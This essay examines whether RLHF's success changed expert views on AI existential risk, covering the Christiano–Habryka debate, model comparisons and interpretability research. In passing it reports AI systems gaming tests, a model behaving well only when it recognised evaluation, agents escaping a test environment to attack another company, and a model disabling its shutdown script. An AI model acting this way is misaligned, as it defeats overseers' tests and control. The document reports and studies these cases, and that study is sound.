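None of the five named accounts in the table gives RLHF as the main cause of the change of mind, which is some evidence against the acceptance view. If RLHF were the main cause for half of all converts, and they always said so, the chance of this result would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If it were the main cause for only a tenth of converts, the chance would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. So even a few accounts make a dominant role for RLHF unlikely, but we would need many more to rule out a modest one. The calculation also treats the five as a random sample. They are far from random, because famous people are easier to find than, for example, an engineer who became uneasy while watching a reward model go wrong and told only her manager.

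### People who know the technique and disagree

Several prominent researchers have seen RLHF succeed and still reject claim 3 or claim 4. Their reasons differ, and one researcher's reasons include RLHF's success.

LeCun saw the same progress as Hinton and Bengio and drew the opposite conclusion. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that LeCun thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero. One of his arguments is that language models are a dead end. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and if each token has a probability e of taking it irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

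(1 − e)^n

If the chance of error per token, e, is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than one chance in 20,000. Training can reduce e, but LeCun held that it could not remove the problem. He also argues that intelligence doesn't naturally lead to a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build AI around explicit objectives with guardrails.

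The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Models that reason at length can detect errors and go back, and they now solve problems using far longer answers than the formula would allow. In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, Russell also objected that somebody has to specify the guardrails correctly, which is the difficulty in claim 1. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world, so in 2026 his business depended on the view that language models are the wrong path.

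Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the education company Coursera, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After ChatGPT's release he asked people who disagreed to explain how AI could cause extinction, and found their answers vague. In late 2023 he gave GPT-4 access to an imaginary function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and suggested that humans were the cause. He couldn't get it to call the function, however he worded the request.

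GPT-4's refusal probably owed a good deal to post-training, including RLHF. Ng treated this good behaviour as evidence that people will be able to control AI later, so RLHF helped to make him less worried. The founders could reply that anyone can tell that starting a nuclear war is a bad way to cut emissions, so the experiment did not test claim 2. Ng also argues, without relying on chatbots, that people have long experience of controlling things more powerful than any individual, such as companies and states. In 2025 he was still telling audiences that general AI was overhyped.

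In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that RLHF protects ordinary users from accidental harm, such as a chatbot that turns abusive, but offers little protection against people who set out to misuse a model. Two years later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to adapt. They also argued that a system will have to prove itself on less important work before anyone gives it control of something important.

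This is a serious objection to claims 3 and 4, and it doesn't require claim 2 to be false. But the trial period works only if people can tell good performance from bad, and the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues became worse at this. The trial period also offers less protection against harm that happens while a company is still testing a system before deployment.

The disagreement has narrowed in some respects. At a conference in late 2025, Kapoor discussed common ground with the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. Pariser reports in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that both expected AI might advance rapidly in the short term. In a joint article soon afterwards, the two camps also agreed that alignment is unsolved. Someone can therefore accept much of claim 2 and still call AI a normal technology.

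Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 study that separated RLHF's fixable problems from its fundamental ones, is the most awkward case for the acceptance view. Few people know RLHF's failures better, yet Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* (June 2026) describes him as relatively unworried about extinction by rogue AI. He doubts that intelligence much beyond the human level would bring overwhelming power, and he is more concerned that a few companies will control very powerful systems while everyone else becomes dependent on them. He accepts that the situation is urgent and supports a pause in AI development. But he rejects the founders' remedy and would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he fears what the creators would do.

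Casper shows that a person can know RLHF's failures thoroughly and still not accept claim 3. Most of the people in Field's survey knew much less about those failures. Field used 42 of Gates's transcripts to help write his survey statements, and he found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who saw AI as a controllable tool knew less of the safety literature. Of all 111 respondents, 58% had either never heard of scalable oversight, the founders' own remedy for claim 2, or had heard of it but knew no more. As with the AI Impacts surveys, though, this knowledge may be as much a result of worry as a cause of it.

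### The summer of 2026

Until recently, people who worried about claims 3 and 4 were losing the public argument. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many users. Lovely describes in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* how this put the pessimists on the defensive. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, declared that their predictions had been wrong. RLHF had not changed, but people had lowered their estimate of how fast AI was improving and become less willing to listen, which is what we would expect if capability was the main influence all along.

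In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania, outside investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored and to beat it.

Concern quickly became more public. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for a mechanism to slow AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that his posts received more than 100 million views.

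The employees' messages to one another suggest that many had long held these views. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi calls this a preference cascade, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next.

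A cascade can lead many people to voice concern without changing anyone's beliefs. Ten engineers might all privately think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first is willing to say so even if nobody else has, the second if one colleague has, the third if two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the first engineer instead waited for one other person to begin, none of them would speak, even though they would all still believe the chance was 10%.

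Some people did report new doubts. Nine of the employees who spoke to The Irish Times said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met after the July attack to discuss what to do, and researchers questioned whether they could control the systems they were building. But the attack came during a period of rapid progress, and people often mention the two together. Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google, said he had been working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and that AI was "already progressing too fast".

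### Testimony from people who built RLHF

Later in September, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who led the early work on applying RLHF to language models, put the chance of human extinction at about a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called ridiculously high.

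Irving was already worried about superintelligence before the July attack, and had recorded a long interview about its dangers on 29 June (Reed, 2026). In it he gave a version of claim 2, expecting a "phase shift" when models pass human intelligence and increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. He had been working on the problem since before RLHF produced its first good summary. He also told 80,000 Hours that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow AI down.

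Christiano's case is similar. In September he said he now believed there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers went as fast as they could. But thezvi (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. His estimate of when the danger would arrive had changed, and much of the evidence he gives concerns capability. He said October's surge of AI results in mathematics had been "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member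 says* (2026).

He has not changed his mind about RLHF either. He told reporters in October that it was extremely difficult to scale and would "probably break down at some point". So two of the people most responsible for the technique do not think its success answers claim 2, which is consistent with what they wrote before it succeeded.

The Palisade interviews can't be used to estimate how common such views are. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. For comparison, Insider.gr reports a survey from late spring in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. That outcome is less extreme than extinction, so if the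 two groups held similar views, the experts' estimate should have been higher than Irving's and Nanda's.

People on every side have money or positions at stake, which complicates their accounts. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and LeCun has a company to promote. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should certainly be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics have long dismissed the industry's warnings as a way to advertise how powerful its products are. But thezvi points out that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if the warnings were advertising.

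Hindsight can also distort these accounts. A researcher who explains in 2026 why she became worried in 2023 knows which events turned out to matter, and a striking demonstration or a famous attack makes a better story than several years of slowly growing unease. This bias would hide RLHF's influence if researchers became worried gradually, through daily contact with reward models that went wrong. An account is therefore more trustworthy when something written at the time supports it, as Irving's June interview does.

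### Whether failures moved people more than success

Christiano's plan relied on failures to make people take the deeper problem seriously, and in one sense events in 2026 supported this. After an AI system misbehaved in public, a letter with over 1,000 signatures followed within weeks. After RLHF's success with ChatGPT, there was no comparable response from people who cited the technique as their reason for taking the problem seriously.

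However, the July attack was not clearly a failure of RLHF. The agents were trying to beat a test, which did not require a human rater to make a mistake. Christiano does connect the attack to how companies train AI. He argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat or manipulate people to get them, and that penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Reinforcement learning can do this with any kind of score, including one that a program assigns, so the attack could alarm an engineer without changing their opinion of human feedback.

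The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was much closer to the failure the founders had predicted, and millions of people could see it. Yet a few months later, after the release of GPT-5, the pessimists were on the defensive. Sycophancy was embarrassing and sometimes harmful, but it seemed a company could fix it in a week. The agents had attacked another company on their own initiative, which looked much more like claim 3.

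## Arguments about what would have happened otherwise

RLHF's success could lead people to listen to its founders only if the founders deserved credit for it, and safety researchers disagree about whether they did. Some think companies would soon have built RLHF without them. Others think the founders made a large and harmful difference, because RLHF helped OpenAI make a product that set off a race.

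Both sides make claims about what would have happened if Christiano and his colleagues had worked on something else. Nobody can observe that, so people rely on guesses about money and on comparisons between models that differ in other ways besides their use of RLHF.

### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

In early 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers write, made the case against RLHF to Christiano. He said RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and that the combined effect was like adding about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF.

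Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. Anyone could easily try it, and OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users, while its earlier models were mainly for developers. The underlying model was also much better than GPT-3, and few people had noticed the improvement. He thought the public would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

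Habryka defended his figure with a rough calculation. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what large technology companies spent internally. He thought this total varied by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on which products did well:

$200–500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50–125 billion

ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of that to be worth $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far. Another participant thought the largest companies would together spend closer to $50 billion. With Habryka's own figure of $100 billion for new companies, the total is $150 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for about 27% of the variation.

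Christiano at first objected that if every influence on AI investment were as large as Habryka supposed, they would add up to far more than the variation they were meant to explain. He later pointed out a weakness in this objection. Independent influences partly cancel, so a hundred of them worth $10 billion each produce a typical variation of

√(100 × 10²) = 100

or $100 billion, when simple addition would give $1,000 billion. He also realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. On that definition $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total, and he was probably happy to agree with it.

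| Quantity | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Much the same, on Habryka's definition |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | At least half | Small |
| How much sooner it arrives because of Christiano's work | No figure | A few days |

Christiano reached his "few days" by guessing that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. If the figure was 0.3%, four years of progress arrived about four days early. His estimate covers only his own influence, through both RLHF and his early work on training language models. The $10 billion is an estimate of the effect of a product released almost two years after he left the company.

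We can compare the two positions by multiplying RLHF's share of the credit by the time ChatGPT saved. The middle of Habryka's range is 12 weeks, and a 50% share of that is 6 weeks. The middle of Christiano's range is 2.5 weeks. He gave no percentage for RLHF's share, but if it was 10%, the result is a quarter of a week, or about two days. The results differ by a factor of 24, and the differences in time saved and in RLHF's share contribute about equally to the gap.

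One question is how much a dollar of new investment speeds up AI development. Habryka thought money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does, and he counted it as three to five times as harmful. The other question is how much better RLHF makes a chatbot than imitation does, and the participants had some evidence about that.

They also disagreed about how bad a faster pace would be. Christiano thought people were doing very little work per week to reduce the risks in 2018, so having an event like ChatGPT alert people to AI a week earlier would do little harm and might even help. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. Habryka worried most about the number of companies involved, because he thought regulation would be much harder with both Microsoft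 and Google committed to AI.

### The davinci models

Two models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family seemed to offer a direct test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation. It trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF and released it two days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives some numbers, although Scale supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and so had an interest in the result.

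The first test was to classify 250 restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, 002 was right 91.6% of the time and 003 was right 87.2% of the time. The standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Without examples, 003 scored more than 30% higher than 002 and did about as well as 002 had with examples. 003 could also write rhyming poems, which 002 mostly could not. But it was wordier, averaging 42 words to 002's 23 when Scale asked for a one-sentence summary.

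This matches Bai and colleagues' earlier finding that RLHF helps most when the prompt contains no examples. The finding partly supports both sides. A developer could get similar results from 002 by writing a better prompt, as Christiano would expect. But most members of the public type a question without any examples, and their reaction made ChatGPT famous.

Comparing 002 with 003 does not fully isolate the effect of human ratings, because 002 had also learned from them. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* relays OpenAI's description of the method used for 002, called FeedME. OpenAI trained the model to imitate answers written by people and answers from its own models that raters had given 7 out of 7. OpenAI therefore used human ratings to select part of the training data for 002, and for 003 it also used them to reward new answers. Some people use "RLHF" to cover both methods, and in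 that sense the comparison leaves out part of what RLHF contributed. OpenAI also cautioned that it might have trained different models on different data, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

For most of 2022, many researchers did not know that 002 had been trained without RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* blamed RLHF for 002's tendency to give the same few answers, and its author corrected the post after learning that OpenAI had trained 002 differently. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (2025) accuses the company of deliberately misleading people about 002. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation.) One reader replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said 002 was the RLHF model from its InstructGPT paper, though this was easy to assume from its documentation. Another said he knew of nobody who had read the documentation correctly between January and October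 2022. Whatever OpenAI intended, some of what researchers believed about RLHF's effects at the time was based on a model trained without it.

### Microsoft's early Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known internally as Sydney, which soon began insulting and threatening some users. Habryka considered this a test of what would have happened without RLHF. He believed Microsoft had trained a powerful OpenAI model with the next best method after RLHF, and he thought the result was too erratic to succeed as a product.

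The Bing case concerns a different quality from the one Scale measured, because Scale gave its models ordinary tasks, while Bing's users were often trying to provoke it. One participant in the exchange suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers and more to prevent bad ones. If so, RLHF could make a modest difference on ordinary tasks but a large difference to whether a company is willing to release the model.

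But Bing also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. Bing also searched the web while it talked, so it could read news stories about its own outbursts and continue in the same style. Microsoft may have done the imitation training badly, since Bing often repeated itself and 002 did not. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he offered to bet that Bing would keep failing much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more imitation training and no RLHF.

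It is also uncertain whether Microsoft made Bing Chat without RLHF. In a long public account of how the company had made the chatbot safe, one of its managers described fine-tuning and automated tests but did not mention RLHF. Roach writes in *Microsoft ignored Bing Chat warnings* that the warnings OpenAI had reportedly given Microsoft before the release proved correct. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had said the model needed more training.

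Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, suggested in Communications of the ACM that Microsoft might have applied an existing RLHF system to a newer model and found that it did not work. This is possible because a reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. If Marcus is right, Bing would be a failure of RLHF. The New Yorker later reported that Microsoft did use RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers, but it is unclear whether this was before or after the public release. Microsoft has not disclosed enough to establish how it trained Sydney, as OpenAI did for the davinci models.

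Some of the trouble also began before the rush to compete with ChatGPT. Microsoft had been testing Sydney in India since late 2021, and users there complained in November 2022 that it was rude. Microsoft kept the chatbot as a product after the public release, but had to restrict it. Roach reports that the company limited the number of replies in a session, then gradually relaxed the limit as it refined the model.

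The development of open models later in 2023 is better evidence than either comparison. According to Lambert, imitation alone could produce an impressive chatbot early in the year, but not a competitive one by the end. So Christiano was probably right that imitation could have produced much of the initial amazement, and Habryka was right that training on preferences had commercial value. Hinton, who credits RLHF for OpenAI's lead over Google, is closer to Habryka's view.

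### Whether others would have built it anyway

Christiano said he had never doubted that somebody would develop RLHF. He thought his work was valuable because he did it before it mattered commercially, so that researchers could start sooner on what came next. He named John Schulman as an example of someone else who might have done it. Schulman had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano, and said the only other laboratory with such a system before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

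Habryka's standard is reasonable, and companies that copied RLHF after ChatGPT cannot meet it. Better evidence comes from before Christiano's work, when Knox and Stone, Akrour and others were already training machines on human judgements for practical reasons, so the idea did not depend on anyone's worry about superhuman AI. Applying it to language required better models. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, tried it on an older kind of language model and found the results too poor to pursue. Once good language models existed, an engineer who wanted them to follow instructions had an obvious reason to try human ratings. Even *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, a 2024 essay, concedes that somebody else would probably have invented RLHF and that the founders' effect was therefore small.

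A critic concluded that Christiano's work must have achieved nothing, for good or ill. Christiano answered that most of science consists of doing things sooner than they would otherwise have been done. If the founders brought RLHF forward by two years, they deserve credit for the earlier research into its failures and blame for the earlier products.

He conceded that the head start had helped the research less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to begin working on fairly small versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked on smaller models. He thought this was the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

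The later history of post-training makes it easier to believe that companies would have developed RLHF on their own. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, say that developers' training recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three, as large-scale reinforcement learning and then many specialist models replaced the single sequence of steps from 2022. Companies that change their methods this readily would probably not have overlooked human preferences for long. However, if RLHF persuaded them to invest in reinforcement learning for language models, as Lambert expects people to conclude, the founders may also have brought forward the reasoning models that followed. The 2023 estimates don't include that effect, so "a few days" could be too low.

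### Hidden problems and false security

Another complaint is that RLHF removes the symptoms of misalignment but not the cause. Raters penalise answers that look bad, so the remaining behaviour looks good but may still be harmful in ways they cannot see. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* says that even junior alignment researchers, including its author, had thought RLHF was a fairly good solution to the problem of specifying goals. It argues that the technique confuses people and distracts them from the core issues.

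One critic suggested judging progress by what happens to society instead of by how one model behaves. In his example, a company can use RLHF to train a program that detects spam, and a spammer can use it to train a program that writes human-sounding messages that persuade people to buy things. He thought the spammer's task was easier. People could end up with more spam even if each program did what its owner wanted.

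Defenders answer that critics are judging RLHF by a purpose it never had. In a response to the 2024 essay, one reader doubted that Christiano ever meant RLHF to give AI the right values. RLHF might still be useful if AI develops gradually, without sudden jumps in ability or deception, because people would then get helpful work out of models along the way. Others point out that without such training, a chatbot would readily tell anyone how to make anthrax.

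Christiano further argued that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce and study, because researchers can still train models without it, or use deliberately weak raters and have better-informed people check the verdicts. Wen and colleagues later did much the same with their hurried evaluators. Christiano also doubted that leaving superficial problems unsolved would force anyone to look for deep solutions. He expected companies to use RLHF later, or to find a cruder way to hide the same problems.

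His first reply is convincing for researchers, but it doesn't help people who only see the finished product. Andrew Ng tried to persuade GPT-4 to start a nuclear war, failed, and took its good behaviour as a reason to worry less. In the AI Impacts surveys, as many researchers thought Russell's problem was unusually hard after ChatGPT as before, so there is no sign that many of them came to worry less too. If RLHF created a false sense of security in the field, it was a mild one, at least in the first year.

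### Whether RLHF used up credibility

People who warn of an unfamiliar danger depend on others' trust, and some critics think safety researchers lost that trust through RLHF. When someone estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities and 30 on alignment, a critic objected that the second number was too high because all the work on RLHF was capabilities research. If he was right, those numbers would lead an outsider to overestimate how many people were working on claim 2. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about the paper by Casper and colleagues, makes the related complaint that RLHF has undergone "a sort of 'capabilities capture'", in which its usefulness for capability has become more prominent than its effect on safety.

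Christiano considered a stronger version of this objection. If training AI on human judgements can never be made safe, then working on RLHF conceals that fact and weakens what should be a firm consensus among people who worry about AI. He agreed that the argument would be powerful if its premise were true, but he thought the premise was unproven. Most arguments that the approach will fail apply to systems beyond the human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He thought it was an open empirical question whether a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions. Theoretical arguments could make such deception plausible, but they could not justify a probability of 90% instead of 50%.

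He also thought safety researchers would lose credibility by avoiding all useful work. If they refused to work on any problem whose solution might improve a product, they would gain little engineering experience and struggle to put their proposals into practice.

There is very little evidence about who is right. Lambert thinks clumsy refusals by early chatbots are one reason fewer people see RLHF mainly as a safety technique, which suggests that RLHF did some harm to safety's reputation. On the other hand, most alignment researchers appear comfortable with work that might also advance capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) reports a survey of more than a hundred of them, in which about 70% disagreed with the statement that nobody should do such work. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to it.

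### The negative alignment tax

The same essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, gives the most optimistic account of RLHF's adoption. Safety researchers had long expected an alignment tax and hoped at best for a tax of zero. The essay argues that the tax can be negative, meaning that a method can make a model both safer and more capable, and that competition then compels companies to adopt it. Its main example is RLHF, though it grants that the leading laboratories probably did not adopt RLHF out of heartfelt concern about existential risk. It proposes looking for more such methods, since companies will build ever more capable AI whatever safety researchers say.

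Whether RLHF's tax is negative depends on what we compare it with. The scores below are invented.

| Version of a model | Usefulness to customers | Refuses dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 100 | No |
| Trained on feedback to be helpful | 130 | No |
| Trained on feedback to be helpful and harmless | 125 | Yes |

Compared with the first version, the third has a tax of −25, and a company would be foolish not to adopt the training. Compared with the second, it has a tax of 5. One critic of the essay made this point by asking what would happen if the raters were told to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness. He thought the model would be at least as capable, and more capable for anyone who wanted something it would otherwise refuse. The essay's defenders replied that RLHF changes far more than a model's willingness to refuse. Both statements are true of the table.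 Competition explains the move from 100 to 130, but the model becomes safer only in the last step, which lowers the figure to 125.

Another reader distinguished two meanings of "alignment tax". The first is the effect of alignment work on how useful AI is, which can be favourable on average. The second is how much harder it is to build an AI powerful enough to transform society if it must be safe rather than dangerous. RLHF is evidence about the first, but if claim 2 is true, the second could still be very large, because a method that raters can use on a chatbot may not work on a system they cannot judge. The essay's defenders accepted the distinction.

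AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes a similar case to policymakers and investors, who may associate "safety" with delays and lost market share. Its historical example is the F-16 fighter, whose early advocates wanted a lightweight aircraft and were dismissed by military leaders as naive. An investor could find this persuasive and fund alignment research without accepting claims 2 to 4. That helps get methods adopted, but it also means the funding would be weak evidence of what the investor believes.

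### What follows for respect for safety research

Christiano and Habryka disagree about how much RLHF mattered, but on either view, a company's adoption of it is weak evidence that the company respects safety research. If Christiano is right, companies would soon have developed RLHF for commercial reasons, and if Habryka is right, it was so profitable that any company would want it once it existed. For example, if a company that respects safety research had a 98% chance of adopting RLHF and one that doesn't had a 95% chance, learning that a company had adopted it would raise the probability that it respects safety research from 50% to only about 51%.

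The disagreement affects how much credit an informed observer should give the founders. In the earlier example, the machine-learning researcher thought RLHF was three times as likely to succeed if its founders were competent than if they were not, and its success raised her belief in claim 2 from 20% to 25% through the credibility route alone. If she decides that many other teams could have done the same, she might lower that factor from 3 to 1.2. Her confidence in the founders' competence then rises from 50% to only about 55%, and her belief in claim 2 rises from 20% to only 21%. Christiano's modesty about his influence therefore weakens one argument for taking his warnings seriously.

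Habryka is much more critical of RLHF, but his view allows it a larger role in changing people's minds. If RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, it deserves much of the credit for alarming people such as Bengio. But they were reacting to what the model could do, and they did not need to respect its makers' argument to be alarmed by that.

A company's behaviour would be more informative where safety loses it customers, as in the step from 130 to 125 in the table. Even there the motive is uncertain, because the company may train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Concern about claim 2 would be easier to infer if the company paid for protection against failures that its customers, and perhaps its own raters, could not detect.

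## Comparison with other techniques from safety-minded researchers

If companies adopted RLHF because it was profitable, a less profitable method should have spread differently. RLHF can be compared with two other methods promoted by researchers worried about advanced AI: mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause a disaster. Both now have users who don't fully share that worry.

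### Mechanistic interpretability

When a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B", it does so partly through components called induction heads, which find an earlier "A" and what came after it. Explanations like this appeal to people who accept claim 2, because a rater who can't judge a model's work might still be able to check how the model arrived at it.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), he wanted to distinguish this research from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affected a model's output and which many researchers had come to distrust. Several of his collaborators moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since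 at least 2016, and their workshop, BlackboxNLP, had been popular since 2018.

The newcomers often came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and many entered the field because they thought language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing the work because they feared it would advance AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. When its members began submitting papers to conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools.

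The founders of RLHF had published in mainstream venues and left much of their argument out of their papers. The newcomers to interpretability discussed their reasons openly, but mostly in places where other researchers would not see them.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that "mechanistic" had acquired four meanings: explanations in terms of cause and effect, any study of a model's internals, whatever the safety-minded community produced, or interpretability research in general. They argue that NLP researchers adopted the label because it attracted students, grants and attention. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars for such work. An NLP researcher could want some of that money without accepting claims 2 to 4. Companies adopted RLHF without the reasons behind it, whereas these researchers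 already had similar methods and adopted mainly the name.

Saphra and Wiegreffe both have roots in NLP, so their account of the dispute partly reflects one side's view. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is more conciliatory and reports that the clash led both communities to re-examine and combine their methods. It also says both share the goal of AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, which says both groups want social responsibility, knowledge and better tools, but associates concern about catastrophe with the newcomers.

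### Its standing in 2025 and 2026

Mechanistic interpretability now has a regular place at mainstream conferences. A workshop on it at ICML (2024) accepted 93 papers, and its successor at NeurIPS in 2025 drew more than 600 people. ICML (2026) included a third workshop in its official programme. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, hosted *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* in 2025. At TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing, the number of papers on explaining models rose from 2 in 2025 to 11 out of 41 in 2026. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) attributes this rise to mechanistic methods.

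Tools have also spread between the communities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity using a few features at a time, ideally ones people can recognise. Results from Anthropic made the tool popular, and the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) include a benchmark for it.

Researchers can work on mechanistic interpretability without sharing the newcomers' worry about safety. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS called for papers that improve our ability to understand networks through their internal states, and set no condition about safety. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the 2026 organisers Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, says that not knowing how networks work causes problems for both safety and science.

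Even so, writing on interpretability keeps more of the original argument than most writing on RLHF does. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, asks whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no capacity for deception without understanding how it makes decisions. It concludes that fully establishing alignment requires interpretability, because alignment (in the original sense) concerns what a model is trying to achieve. This is close to claim 2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls AI safety one of the defining challenges of our time and warns that RLHF is not robust to a model that only pretends to be aligned. Saphra is an author of both papers. Two papers with overlapping authors can't represent a field, but they show that the argument has at least reached researchers from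 the older tradition.

### How useful it has been

Interpretability has been used far less in practice than RLHF. Orgad and colleagues report that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with changing how anyone trains or tests a model. Orgad and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled a language model better than interpretability methods did.

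The best example of a practical success also happens to support claim 2. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release, the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers responded with a technique called steering. If h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at some point in its processing, steering replaces it with

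h − α × v

where v is the direction in which h shifts when the model recognises a test, and α sets how strongly to push the other way. A common way to find v is to take the average activity on prompts that look like tests and subtract the average on ordinary prompts. With the correction in place, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Its outward behaviour had stopped being a reliable guide, and the researchers partly solved the problem by looking inside.

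Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tells this story in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) to explain why it no longer aims for near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expecting classifiers built on them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In the Sonnet case, simple steering did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions were the cause. The model complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

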